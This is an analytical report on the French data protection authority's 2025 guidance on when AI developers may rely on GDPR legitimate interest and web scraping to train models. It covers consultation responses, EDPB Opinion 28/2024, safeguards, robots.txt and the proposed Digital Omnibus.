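# The CNIL's guidance on legitimate interest and web scraping for AI training

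## The CNIL's second series of AI sheets and the law behind it

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. Since 2024 it has published a series of "how-to sheets" on how developers of AI systems can comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data. Two of the sheets, published on 19 June 2025, cover a common way of building large AI models, in which a company gathers text, images or other material in bulk, often by web scraping (the automated extraction of content from websites), and trains a model on it without asking the people the material concerns. The CNIL sets out when a developer may do this on the basis of "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that does not depend on consent. Companies and civil society groups commented on the drafts in 2024, and draft European guidelines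 followed in July 2026.

### The CNIL's powers

France's data protection act of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL as an independent administrative authority. It advises government, companies and individuals, handles complaints, inspects organisations and punishes breaches. For 2025, the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists 303 staff, a budget of €30.2 million, 20,150 complaints and 323 inspections. A six-member sanctions panel, chaired by someone other than the CNIL's president, can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Fines in 2025 totalled almost €487 million. Nearly all of that came from fines on Google (€325 million) and Shein (€150 million) over advertising and cookies, and neither case concerned AI training.

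The CNIL has limited direct authority over several of the largest American AI developers. When a company operates across the EU, the regulator in the country where it has its main European establishment normally leads on GDPR cases, and for these developers that country is Ireland.

The CNIL set up an AI department in 2023. In a slide presentation, the CNIL (2024) described a team of five with skills in law, machine learning and cognitive science. It also presented a four-part plan: understanding the technology, guiding those who build it, bringing them together, and auditing systems. The how-to sheets belong to the second part.

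### Why training needs a legal basis

Under the GDPR, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A forum post under someone's name and a photograph of a face are both personal data, even if anyone can find them online. Collecting them, storing them and training a model on them all count as "processing". The organisation that decides why and how data are processed is the controller, and the people the data relate to are the data subjects. A developer that chooses its own training data is usually the controller. A contractor that scrapes data on the developer's instructions is a processor and has narrower duties.

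A controller may process personal data only if it has a legal basis. Article 6 GDPR lists six: consent, performance of a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interest.

Consent has to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A developer can often obtain it when it collects data directly from people who can refuse without losing anything. A developer that uses scraped pages or a ready-made dataset has no contact with the data subjects. It would have to identify them, including people mentioned in someone else's post, find a way to reach each of them, and leave out everyone who refused or did not reply. The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), an English synthesis of the sheets, calls gathering consent "often impossible in practice" in such cases. The CNIL regards contract and legal obligation as more exceptional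 grounds, and the public-interest basis serves mainly public bodies. For a private developer, that leaves legitimate interest. The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which presented the draft sheets, had already judged this basis the most appropriate "in the general case".

Even when consent is difficult to obtain, a controller can rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) GDPR only if it meets three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the data subjects must not override it. Lawyers call the third condition the balancing test. The CNIL's position is that a developer that cannot meet all three conditions needs consent. Data subjects can also object under Article 21, on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons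 to continue.

### From the first sheets to the final texts

The CNIL announced an AI action plan in May 2023 and put the first sheets out for consultation that autumn. On 8 April 2024 it published the final versions, which covered defining a purpose, allocating responsibility, choosing a legal basis, reusing existing datasets and assessing risks. The CNIL's *AI* (2024) explains that contributors to that first round had also asked how to meet the conditions of legitimate interest, inform people and handle their rights, and that the authority left these questions for later.

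On 10 June 2024 the CNIL opened a second consultation, on seven draft sheets. Three dealt with legitimate interest, one on the legal basis in general, one on releasing models as open source and one on web scraping. The other four covered informing data subjects, respecting their rights, annotating data and securing the development process. In an accompanying questionnaire, the CNIL asked when a model trained on personal data still contains such data, since models can memorise parts of their training set and an attacker can sometimes extract them.

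Accounts of this consultation differ on its dates. Kristensen, Yildiz and Shen (2024), in *French data protection authority launches new public consultation*, put the launch at 2 July, the date of the CNIL's English statement. They also give 1 September as the closing date, as does *CNIL’s Public Consultation on the Development of AI Systems* (2024), but the CNIL later moved this original deadline to 1 October.

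In its consultation notice, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the CNIL expected to publish the final texts during 2024, but they came out in three stages in 2025. On 7 February, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, it published the sheets on information and on data subjects' rights, which it announced in *AI and GDPR* (2025). The sheets on legitimate interest and web scraping followed on 19 June. The CNIL's *AI* (2025) reports that the authority completed the series on 22 July with sheets on annotation and security and a new one on the status of models, the subject of the questionnaire. It postponed the open-source sheet.

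Anyone quoting the guidance in English should check which version they have. According to *AI & GDPR*, the CNIL was still finalising the translations of the two new sheets in June 2025, and the English texts then online were the 2024 drafts. The CNIL's English synthesis of the finished recommendations is dated 5 January 2026.

### Who answered the consultation

The CNIL received 62 contributions. Its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), published with the two June sheets, lists 28 from companies, 11 from trade bodies and 4 from law or consulting firms, together 69 per cent of the total. The rest came from six individuals, five academic researchers or research groups, four public administrations, three civil society associations and one think tank. The mix had hardly changed since the first consultation, when for-profit organisations sent 29 of the 43 contributions.

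These proportions affect how one should read the summary. The CNIL arranged the arguments by theme and indicated the support for each only in words such as "many", "several" or "one". It named no contributor, though it sometimes mentioned a type, such as civil society representatives or companies that develop models. A position shared by all three civil society associations would account for only three of the 62 contributions, while one shared by the trade bodies could look widespread simply because there were many of them. The count can also understate how many firms hold a view, because the CNIL invited organisations to reply through their federations and a single trade body may speak for hundreds of firms.

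The companies may also have disagreed with each other. They included suppliers of AI systems and firms in health, finance, online advertising and broadcasting. A broadcaster whose website others scrape may well want stricter rules than a developer that does the scraping. The CNIL reported "many" contributions arguing that people cannot reasonably expect developers to use their online data for training, and one arguing that they can. Those "many" could all have been among the 19 contributions from outside business, or some could have come from companies; the summary does not show which. The summary is good evidence of which arguments the CNIL heard and how it replied, but weak evidence of how much support each argument had.

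Some of the original consultation responses can be obtained. In the form for the first consultation, *Fiches pratiques sur la constitution de bases de données d’apprentissage* (2023), the CNIL promised contributors confidentiality but warned that anyone could request their texts as administrative documents. At least one respondent to the second consultation, the data policy think tank Centre for Information Policy Leadership, published its reply online (CIPL (2024)).

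### Legal force and scope

In its *Délibération n° 2024-011 du 18 janvier 2024* (2024), the CNIL adopted its first sheets as a formal *recommandation* under the 1978 act and announced that it would add further topics after consultation. In a note accompanying the English sheets, the CNIL explains that they restate obligations that already bind every controller under the GDPR and add non-binding recommendations. A controller may depart from a recommendation on its own responsibility if it can justify the choice. Some passages are only good practice and go beyond what the GDPR requires.

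The guidance on purpose combines a legal requirement, the CNIL's interpretation of it, and optional good practice. The GDPR requires every controller to define a specific purpose for its processing. For a general-purpose model, the CNIL interprets this to mean that "the development and improvement of an AI system" is too vague, and that the developer should name the type of system and its technically feasible functions. A controller could contest that interpretation. As good practice, a developer can also list the riskiest capabilities it foresees and the functions it has excluded by design, but it can skip this without breaking any rule.

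Several contributors found it hard to tell obligations, recommendations and good practice apart, and asked the CNIL to label each. Some objected that the extra safeguards in the drafts amounted to new duties beyond the GDPR. The CNIL replied that these safeguards are not mandatory as such, but that a developer may need some of them in a given case to pass the balancing test. The CNIL itself will judge, at first instance, whether a developer was justified in departing from its advice. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, hears challenges to the CNIL's sanctions and recommendations, but in 2025 it upheld the authority's position in 97.5 per cent of the 80 cases it decided.

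The sheets cover the development of AI systems (design, dataset creation and training) but not deployment, when people use the finished system. They apply to any machine learning that involves personal data, including general-purpose models and systems that keep learning from usage data. The introductory sheet, *Regulations on the protection of personal data*, excludes processing for law enforcement, state security and defence, and does not deal directly with intellectual property. In it, the CNIL also stresses that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, complements data protection duties and does not replace them. The GDPR can also apply to a developer outside the EU if it targets people in the EU or monitors their behaviour.

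### What the European board settled first

On 4 September 2024, while the French consultation was still open, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree on common positions, four questions about AI models. It pointed out that those authorities had no harmonised view. The EDPB answered with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December, eleven weeks after the CNIL's consultation deadline. The CNIL could therefore use the opinion in its final texts, though contributors had commented on the drafts without it.

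The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always free of personal data. The EDPB answered that it is not, because a model's parameters can retain information about individuals in mathematical form, even though they do not store records as a database does. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set and that queries could produce such data, even by accident. Authorities must assess this case by case, based on the developer's documentation, and take into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

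The EDPB confirmed that developers who meet the three conditions can rely on legitimate interest for both training and deployment. It also repeated that the GDPR sets no hierarchy among the legal bases. This was relevant to a dispute in the French consultation, where civil society representatives had criticised the use of legitimate interest by default and argued for requiring consent. The CNIL sided with the contributors who saw no hierarchy and cited the EDPB's opinion in support. It also drew on the opinion for the factors that determine what data subjects can reasonably expect, and for an additional safeguard concerning the erasure of training data.

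The Irish authority's last question was what happens to a model that was trained unlawfully. An authority can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. If personal data remain in the model and the same company deploys it, the original breach may make the later use unlawful too. A different company that deploys the model should have checked appropriately that the developer did not train it unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation and the earlier breach should not affect it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, and the EDPB warned authorities not to accept a mere assertion.

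The EDPB's opinion is addressed to national authorities, not to companies, and its lists of safeguards are neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. It does not analyse several subjects, including impact assessments, the reuse of data for a new purpose, and sensitive data. Article 9 GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, unless an exception applies. For developers who scrape the web, the omission of sensitive data is the most serious, because they can hardly avoid collecting it. The CNIL had to rely on its own reading of the case law on that point.

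## When legitimate interest can justify training a model

A developer that wants to train on personal data without consent must check its project against all three conditions of legitimate interest and be able to defend the result. The CNIL explained how in one of the two sheets it published in June 2025, available in English as *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026). The first two conditions rule out fairly little. The hardest disputes in the consultation concerned the third, the balancing test.

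### A lawful, precise and real interest

The purpose of processing is the specific reason for using the data, while the interest is the broader benefit that the controller or someone else hopes to gain from the processing. The CNIL presumes an interest legitimate if it is manifestly lawful, defined clearly and precisely enough, and real and present for the organisation rather than speculative. Its examples include scientific research, improving a product and offering users a chatbot. An interest is not legitimate if the planned system is unrelated to the organisation's activities, or if nobody could lawfully deploy it.

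The CNIL's final sheet says that a commercial interest is legitimate if it is not contrary to the law and the processing is necessary and proportionate. Several contributors to the consultation had asked the CNIL to be more explicit about this because European positions diverged. The sheet cites the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in case C-621/22, which concerned a Dutch tennis association and came three days after the consultation closed.

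Other contributors worried that the "real and present" criterion would block research or new lines of business. The CNIL replied that it would not. However, a company that reuses data it collected for another purpose must obtain consent or show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

Contributors disagreed about whether "developing a general-purpose AI model" is a precise enough interest. Some, including model developers, wanted to define the interest by the type of system and its functions, as the CNIL lets them do for the purpose of the processing. Researchers and civil society representatives thought "developing an AI system" was too vague. CIPL, in its *How-to sheets on the development of artificial intelligence systems (second series)*, asked the CNIL to add the development of AI systems to its list of legitimate interests. CIPL calls itself an independent think tank,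 but the contact address on its reply belongs to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, with which it has also published.

At a minimum, the CNIL says, the developer should state whether its objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. The June 2025 summary presents this as an obligation, while the English sheet only recommends it. Either way, one sentence in a privacy policy would be enough. The CNIL gives a precisely defined interest more weight later, in the balancing test. It considers "providing new services to its users" too broad to carry much weight, although its list of acceptable interests includes "developing new systems and features for users", which is hardly narrower.

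### Necessity, and whether volunteers' data would do

Processing is necessary if it can achieve the interest and no less intrusive method would. The CNIL rejected one contributor's argument that using large volumes of data for "AI development" could never rest on legitimate interest, but it expects developers to select their data to avoid personal data they do not need. If two techniques give comparable results, developers should use the one that needs less personal data, so they should not use deep learning by default. They also have to keep up with technical progress, since newer methods may need less personal data.

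CIPL accepted the principle but argued that minimisation cannot mean using less data than a high-quality model requires. It also warned that relying too heavily on substitutes such as synthetic data could make bias harder to prevent. But the developer decides how good its model should be, and so largely decides how much data is "necessary". A regulator could check that claim more easily if it knew how the model would be used. The CNIL treats the use as a relevant criterion when it is known, but for a general-purpose model it usually isn't known.

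The dispute over consent also bears on this condition. The civil society representatives who wanted developers to ask for consent argued that the data of users who agreed would be enough for training. The CNIL replied that no legal basis ranks above another, which doesn't settle whether that data would be enough. If it would, taking everyone else's data would be unnecessary and the second condition would fail. The CNIL's summary contains no evidence either way. The argument looks stronger against a social network, which can ask its own users, than against a developer that trains on the open web and has no users to ask.

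Other laws can also require consent. For example, the EU's Digital Markets Act may require the largest platforms to obtain it before combining personal data from different services.

### Benefits and risks

A developer has to carry out the balancing test case by case. Some contributors thought that no AI developer could pass it, because the processing is so extensive and people would not reasonably expect it. The CNIL refused to draw a general conclusion in either direction and added worked examples.

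A developer's interest carries more weight if the system also benefits other people. For example, a speech-to-text tool can help disabled people fill in administrative forms, and fighting online property fraud benefits a company's users and the public as well as the company. The developer's case is also stronger if the system is used to comply with another law, such as the content moderation duties in the Digital Services Act, or if the developer releases the model openly with sufficient safeguards.

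Several contributors objected to any distinction between commercial and public interests. Criteo (2024), a digital advertising company that trains models to predict and recommend ads, argued that the distinction affects neither a project's level of risk nor the legitimacy of its interest. It pointed out that private projects fund doctoral research and often benefit partners, customers or society as a whole. The CNIL held that an interest benefiting only one private company cannot weigh as much as one that society shares. Criteo has an obvious stake in the answer, but it is right about risk, since a leak does the same damage whoever caused it. However, a project's benefits must be weighed as well as its risks. Criteo's argument about wider benefits fits the CNIL's test fairly well, as long as a company can show those benefits for the project in question.

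The developer weighs its interest against the risks to data subjects, which it rates by likelihood and severity. During development, a training set can leak, people may be unable to find out that they are in it, and systematic collection of their posts can feel like surveillance and discourage them from speaking freely. Once in use, a model may regurgitate personal data, or generate a defamatory article or a fake pornographic image of a real person. The CNIL gives personalised auto-completion in a text editor as an example of a low-risk system.

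Contributors disagreed about which risks a developer must consider. Some wanted developers to consider everything from discrimination to environmental damage, and others only risks specific to development. The CNIL kept its middle position. Developers must consider systemic risks that appear in use but originate in development, such as discrimination caused by an unrepresentative dataset, but not every possible risk of deployment.

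### What data subjects can reasonably expect

Under the balancing test, people should not be surprised by how a controller uses their data or by the consequences. A privacy notice is only one indicator of what people expect, so a controller cannot make a use expected simply by announcing it.

The CNIL gives two examples involving private exchanges. In the first, an online coaching platform wants to train a chatbot on conversations between clients and their coaches. The platform needs the clients' consent because they may have shared sensitive matters and expect confidentiality. In the second, a company wants to use private exchanges between two people in an online meeting to develop or improve a model that summarises meetings. Those people would not reasonably expect this use either, even though the model would be used for the same kind of activity that produced the data.

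For data that anyone can find online, the relevant factors include the type of website, its restrictions (such as a robots.txt file), the type of publication and any relationship between the person and the developer. An article on an open blog is not private, but a social network post with restricted access may be.

The CNIL had already punished a company that ignored such restrictions. According to the CNIL's *Data scraping* (2024), Kaspr sold a browser extension that gave customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. Its database held about 160 million contacts, and it had collected details even from users who had chosen to mask them. In December 2024 the CNIL fined it €240,000. The EDPB's *Data scraping* lists the lack of a legal basis among the breaches, alongside failures on retention, information and access. Kaspr kept details for five years after each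 update, which generally came when someone changed jobs. It did not inform the people concerned until 2022, and then only in English.

The CNIL also ordered Kaspr to change its practices. If Kaspr could not tell which details people had restricted, it had three months to inform everyone concerned that it held their data and that they could object, and it could use the data only for that purpose. The CNIL closed the order in March 2026.

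Kaspr sold contact details rather than training a model. Selling them is a more direct intrusion than training, so the case is a poor guide to AI scraping in general. It does show that the CNIL will enforce the rules against a scraper that disregards people's visibility settings. Those settings are also among the factors in the AI sheet.

Many contributors argued that nobody could have expected AI training before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They added that people have no relationship with the developers and receive no information from them. They also said that expecting a search engine to index a page is different from expecting a company to train on it. One contributor replied that such use has become foreseeable, particularly since ChatGPT. The CNIL accepts that, given recent technology, people may be aware that third parties could collect and reuse what they post, but it does not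 accept that people expect this everywhere and for every kind of data.

The CNIL's open-ended list of factors does not include the date of publication. Someone who posted on a public forum in 2012 may know today that companies train on such posts, but could not have taken that into account when writing. The contributors' argument is strongest for such old material, and the CNIL does not answer it in its reply.

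### Safeguards and the right to opt out

If the balance is unfavourable to the developer, additional safeguards can change the outcome. They must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so ordinary data security and minimisation do not count.

Many of the measures are technical. To reduce memorisation, a developer can remove duplicates and rare records from the training data, keep the model small relative to the dataset, or use differential privacy, a technique that mathematically limits how much any one person's data can influence the result. The developer can also filter the model's outputs and open a help desk where people can report regurgitated data. If these steps make the model anonymous, the CNIL counts that as a particularly strong guarantee.

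Some contributors thought a shorter list would be enough, consisting of filtering, removing duplicates and training models to refuse certain requests. Criteo also disputed the ratio of model size to data as a measure of risk, arguing that very large models are essential to deep learning. It said regurgitation and extraction are extremely rare. The published summary of its reply contains no figures to support this, and Criteo's own models do not generate content, so its claim is weak evidence about chatbots. The CNIL kept model size on its list.

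The most contested safeguard was a discretionary right to object. The CNIL suggests letting people opt out without giving the reasons that Article 21 ordinarily requires. They should be able to do so before training begins, for instance through an easily found checkbox, and without losing any part of the service. The CNIL also recommends waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, because requests are much harder to satisfy once a model exists.

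Several contributors said this went further than Article 21, or even contradicted it, since the legislator had already balanced the interests there. Criteo argued that relying on legitimate interest should not bring extra constraints such as a discretionary opt-out. CIPL said the idea seemed useful, but its feasibility and its effect on model performance needed more thought. Both warned that objections could make training data less representative if some groups opted out more than others.

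The claim of contradiction is weak, because Article 21 does not prevent a controller from honouring objections it could have refused. The more serious complaint is that an optional measure may become compulsory in practice. The CNIL lists the opt-out as an optional safeguard but says it can be decisive in the balancing test, so a developer that leaves it out needs other strong safeguards.

Opt-out lists, which people would join before anyone collects their data, met broader resistance. Many contributors called them unworkable because a scraper has no link with the people concerned and often cannot identify them. CIPL added that a developer would have to search its datasets for named people it would otherwise never have identified, which could increase the privacy risk. Several contributors preferred a national or European list set up by law and run by a public body, like Bloctel, the French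 register for refusing sales calls. The CNIL kept the lists only as a measure to use "when appropriate" and encouraged the development of technical solutions. A shared register would spare people from contacting every developer, but developers would still have trouble matching names to scraped text.

### Where the CNIL draws the line

The CNIL ends the sheet with one case in which a developer probably cannot rely on legitimate interest and three in which it generally can.

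| System | Training data | Purpose and safeguards | Balancing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | Images collected indiscriminately from many websites, without excluding pornographic sites, for example | Purpose stated as "the provision of new services"; no measures against memorisation or extraction | Unlikely to pass |
| Forum chatbot | Posts that users made freely and manifestly public; no private messages or account data | Helps people search the forum; advance discretionary opt-out, linked from a notice on the homepage | Generally passes |
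| Text generator | Freely accessible text that data subjects manifestly made public; no protected works whose owners object | Limits on memorisation and harmful output; help with exercising rights; sources named publicly | May generally pass |
| Self-checkout video system | A shop's own recordings, kept in a form that limits reidentification | Improves the detection of customers' errors; customers are informed and can object easily | May generally pass |

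In all three passing cases, the developer restricts what it collects or keeps and gives people some practical way to use their rights. A commercial motive, the use of generative AI and a direct relationship with the data subjects are not decisive. The forum and the shop have such a relationship, but the text generator does not. Only the forum case explicitly includes the discretionary opt-out, which supports the CNIL's statement that it is not always required.

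The developer in the failing example does almost everything wrong, so the example does not show which fault would be enough on its own to rule out legitimate interest. A company that scraped just as widely but took good measures against memorisation would fall between the cases, and the CNIL does not say whether it could rely on legitimate interest.

The text generator example also differs from current practice, because its developer uses only text that the data subjects themselves manifestly made public. Large web datasets contain many news reports and comments in which one person writes about another. In the web scraping sheet, the CNIL dropped the words "manifestly made public" from a recommendation because they could be too restrictive and would require developers to judge users' intentions, but it kept them in both of these examples. The text generator example may therefore not cover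 developers of large language models.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed settling part of this argument through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* outlines the two amendments that matter most here. A new Article 88c GDPR would confirm that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI systems. A new Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data.

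For training in France, Article 88c would mostly confirm what the CNIL already accepts. But it would bind every national authority and also cover the operation of AI systems, which the CNIL's sheets leave out. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes in *Digital Regulation* that the proposals would bring more legal certainty but not fundamentally reverse policy.

Member states changed their minds about Article 88c during 2026. In March, Latvia objected that special rules for AI would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies (Council of the EU, 2026). In April, Agence Europe (2026) reported that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, explicitly rejected the article. By 21 October, the Council had restored the article as Article 88bis in its agreed negotiating position.

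Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the Council's exception for sensitive data covers only data that incidentally remain in training data, not data collected deliberately. A company that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

Commentators disagree about how much of the balancing test would remain. The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, argues in its statement on the Council vote (2026) that the text would automatically presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company uses data for AI. It says the added references to the right to object and to technical safeguards change nothing, because those duties apply anyway. Cornelißen argues that the balancing test survives because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), to which the new article refers.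 The CNIL's examples would remain useful on Cornelißen's reading, whereas on noyb's even the indiscriminate image generator would start with the presumption in its favour. noyb is campaigning against the change, but the legislator could remove its concern about an automatic presumption by stating in the article that the test still applies.

The Omnibus provisions on the GDPR had not become law by early December 2026. The Council can begin negotiations with the Parliament only once the Parliament has a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected one in February 2027. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the camps in the Parliament were still far apart in October, and members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy rules. Until the two institutions agree, developers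 have to meet the three conditions as they stand.

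## What the CNIL expects of developers who scrape the web

Scraping makes the three conditions harder to meet because it collects data about so many people at once. In *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the English version of its scraping sheet, the CNIL writes that the practice is "not prohibited per se" but needs a case-by-case analysis. In earlier decisions, it held that public authorities could not scrape to detect offences without a specific legal framework, but it accepted scraping to search the internet for leaked information, under strict safeguards. It has also asked for legislation on scraping, and without such a law it applies the general rules of the GDPR.

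The CNIL reports that several contributors to the 2024 consultation wanted a ban on scraping, or at least on using legitimate interest as its legal basis. Others said that developers need the volume and variety of data on the open web, and that they have to compete with companies that have already scraped it. The competition argument concerns fairness between companies, so it adds little to a developer's side of the balancing test.

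The CNIL kept its case-by-case approach. Developers must always take the measures that follow from data minimisation, but they need additional safeguards only where the balancing test would otherwise fail.

### Measures that every scraper must take

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Development of an AI system*, lists the mandatory measures. A developer has to:

- define precise collection criteria in advance;
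- filter out categories of data it does not need, such as bank or location data;
- leave out whole types of site where it cannot filter, for example sites used mainly by minors;
- delete irrelevant data that it collected anyway, as soon as it identifies them;
- leave out sites that clearly object to scraping, through a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell humans from robots).

In its checklist *Développement des systèmes d'IA* (2025), the CNIL adds that developers should justify how many people the data concern, how detailed the data are and how far back they go. A developer that scrapes twenty years of forum posts should therefore be able to explain why it needs the older posts.

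Several contributors opposed the mandatory measures. One doubted that effective pre-collection filters exist. Others said that deleting irrelevant data immediately would be disproportionate at such volumes, and that nobody can say what is irrelevant to a general-purpose model. The CNIL responded to the point about filters by requiring developers to exclude entire types of site where filtering fails. It did not define irrelevance. Bank details are easy to classify as irrelevant, since account numbers are of no use in training a language model. A private person's name in a local news story is harder to classify, because the developer can argue that the whole article is useful text.

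The draft treated the exclusion of objecting sites as an additional safeguard rather than a mandatory one. The CNIL then made respect for robots.txt and CAPTCHAs mandatory because both are widespread and clearly express a site's opposition. Publishers can also use them to protect their copyright. The change partly met the demands of contributors who wanted most of the recommendations to be required. It probably did not much surprise critics of the mandatory measures, several of whom had named robots.txt among the few exclusions that a regulator could reasonably demand.

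### Why robots.txt protects personal data poorly

A year after the sheet came out, an engineer in the CNIL's AI department examined how well these signals work. Darous (2026), in *S’opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs*, explains that robots.txt dates from 1994, when publishers used it to guide search engines. In a text file at the root of its site, the publisher names a robot (or uses an asterisk for all robots) and lists the pages, directories or file types that the robot may or may not visit. About 30 million of the 37 million domains in a late 2023 crawl by the non-profit organisation Common Crawl had such a file. This supports the CNIL's claim that the format is widespread, but it doesn't show how many sites refuse robots, because a file can also let them all in.

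The robots.txt file cannot physically stop a robot from reading it and collecting the pages anyway. Darous cites reports by the internet company Cloudflare and the magazine *Wired* that the AI search company Perplexity did so on a large scale. A publisher also cannot use the file to refuse all AI training robots as a class. It must either name each one, which it can do only for robots it knows about, or refuse every robot, including those of search engines.

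CAPTCHAs block access, and nearly a third of the million most visited sites have them. However, AI models solve them more and more easily, and scrapers can pay people to solve the rest. Some newer versions track each visitor's behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. A site that adopts one to protect its users' data from scrapers therefore has to collect more data about its visitors.

The main defect for data subjects is that the publisher decides whether to admit robots. A forum member cannot refuse collection of their own posts if the forum admits them, and someone whose neighbour writes about them on a blog has no say. The publisher's permission is also poor evidence of what its users want, because the publisher may have commercial reasons to let robots in. It may want chatbots to cite its pages, or it may sell access, as *Le Monde* did in a partnership with OpenAI.

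Newer formats do not solve this problem. Publishers can use ai.txt, proposed by the company Spawning, to refuse AI training by file type. They can also reserve their rights over parts of a site with TDMRep, a protocol from a community group of the web standards body W3C, but fewer than 0.002 per cent of sites in the Common Crawl data had adopted it. Darous concludes that a way for each person to object still has to be built. The CNIL encourages developers to help create common standards and to follow any that emerge.

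### Safeguards that depend on the balance

Some of the additional safeguards limit what developers collect. A developer can list sites to exclude by default, and Hogan Lovells gives health forums, pornographic sites and genealogical databases as examples. Most contributors who commented on this measure thought it feasible. A developer can also collect only freely accessible data, by which the CNIL means content that anyone can read without an account and that people know they are making public.

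Other safeguards apply after collection. The developer can anonymise the data immediately or, failing that, pseudonymise them by replacing names and other direct identifiers. It can also avoid using identifiers to link information about the same person from different sites. The opt-outs and opt-out lists discussed in the previous section also belong to this group.

The CNIL also recommends that developers publicise the collection widely, for example through online articles, and ask the scraped sites to display a notice. Several contributors objected to publishing a list of the sites, citing trade secrets and the security of their models. In its checklist, the CNIL asks for precise sources only when a developer scrapes a limited number of sites. A developer with very many sources can name categories, at least those that pose the most risk to people. This is workable for the developer, but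 someone who learns that "discussion forums" were a source still does not know whether the developer scraped theirs.

The CNIL kept respect for terms of use as a recommendation, although some contributors wanted developers to scrape only sites whose terms allow it. One contributor argued that a robot can obey an automatic signal but cannot in practice respect an objection written into terms. Darous explains that a scraper would have to collect the terms of every domain, find the relevant clauses and turn them into rules, although no two sites word them alike. This is a weaker excuse for a company that builds language models, since it could have a model read the terms, though the model would still make mistakes.

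Ignoring terms of use can still be unlawful. The CNIL points out that a developer must obey them where they bind it by contract, and a publisher can also use them to reserve its copyright. Under the GDPR, Hogan Lovells and Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* both include them among the site restrictions that affect people's reasonable expectations. According to Hogan Lovells, the CNIL considers that scraping in breach of such restrictions is not something people can expect. A developer that ignores terms of use may therefore fail the balancing test, even though obeying them is not a mandatory scraping measure.

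The CNIL had also planned a voluntary register of organisations that scrape the web to develop AI. Many of the companies that could have appeared in it objected that few would sign up, that a French register would fragment the European market, and that its entries would be hard to keep accurate. They also thought it unfair to single out AI developers when other businesses scrape too. The CNIL suspended the project "for the moment", because low participation would have made the register useless to data subjects. The prediction of low participation came partly from companies that could make it true by not signing up. Several contributors suggested creating a French or European register by law instead, which could make registration compulsory.

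### Four pages in one crawl

Suppose a company crawls French-language sites to train a general-purpose language model and reaches a public personal blog whose robots.txt file does not prohibit scraping. The company can generally collect the posts if the rest of its project passes the balancing test. It must still remove data it does not need, and if the blogger describes a friend's depression, the company must delete that passage once it identifies it.

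The robot then reaches a local newspaper whose robots.txt file disallows all robots. Anyone can read the articles, but the company must leave the site out because the CNIL requires developers to respect a clear objection. It would be less clear whether the company had to do so if the file disallowed only other developers' robots by name, since the publisher would not have expressed a clear objection to the company.

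The third site is a health forum. The CNIL suggests excluding such forums by default as an additional safeguard, but data minimisation already requires this company to exclude it, because the company does not need the members' health data and cannot reliably filter it out of conversations about illness. The developer of a medical model might need the posts, but it would then have to find an exception in Article 9 GDPR.

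Finally, the robot finds a link to a social network post that only logged-in users can see. None of the mandatory measures expressly covers login walls. But the person who wrote the post has less reason to expect a stranger to collect it, and by collecting it the company would give up a safeguard that could tip the balance in its favour. The company should skip the post unless its other safeguards are unusually strong.

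### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

The blogger's remark about a friend shows why sensitive data are a problem for every large crawl. Article 9 contains an exception for data that the data subject has manifestly made public, but this requires a clear and knowing act by that person, and the friend took no such step. On a strict reading, the company therefore broke the law when it copied the page.

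The CNIL avoids this result by relying on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU about search engines. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator's duty arises from listing a page in the results for a person's name, and it checks the page when that person asks.
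2. A scraper that does not target sensitive data, and whose settings greatly limit the risk of collecting them, is in a comparable position.
3. The ban therefore applies to the scraper only within the same kind of limits. Collecting some sensitive data by accident is not unlawful in itself, but the developer must do what it can to keep them out and must delete them once it knows it has them.

Several contributors welcomed this reasoning, while others rejected the comparison with search engines. The critics argued that the Court had considered search engines' role in informing the public, which developers who train models do not share. They added that nobody had applied the judgment to scraping by other companies before, and that European authorities disagreed about it. One supporter replied that large language models now inform people too. That is a fair point about chatbots, but it would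 not help the developer of an image generator or a voice synthesiser.

A civil society association objected that developers cannot keep sensitive data out because they cannot tell it apart from the rest of the data they hold. It argued that until they can, nobody should be allowed to process online personal data on a large scale. Another contributor cited the same difficulty to argue that the deletion duty was too strict, saying that deletion might be technically impossible because the definition of sensitive data is so broad.

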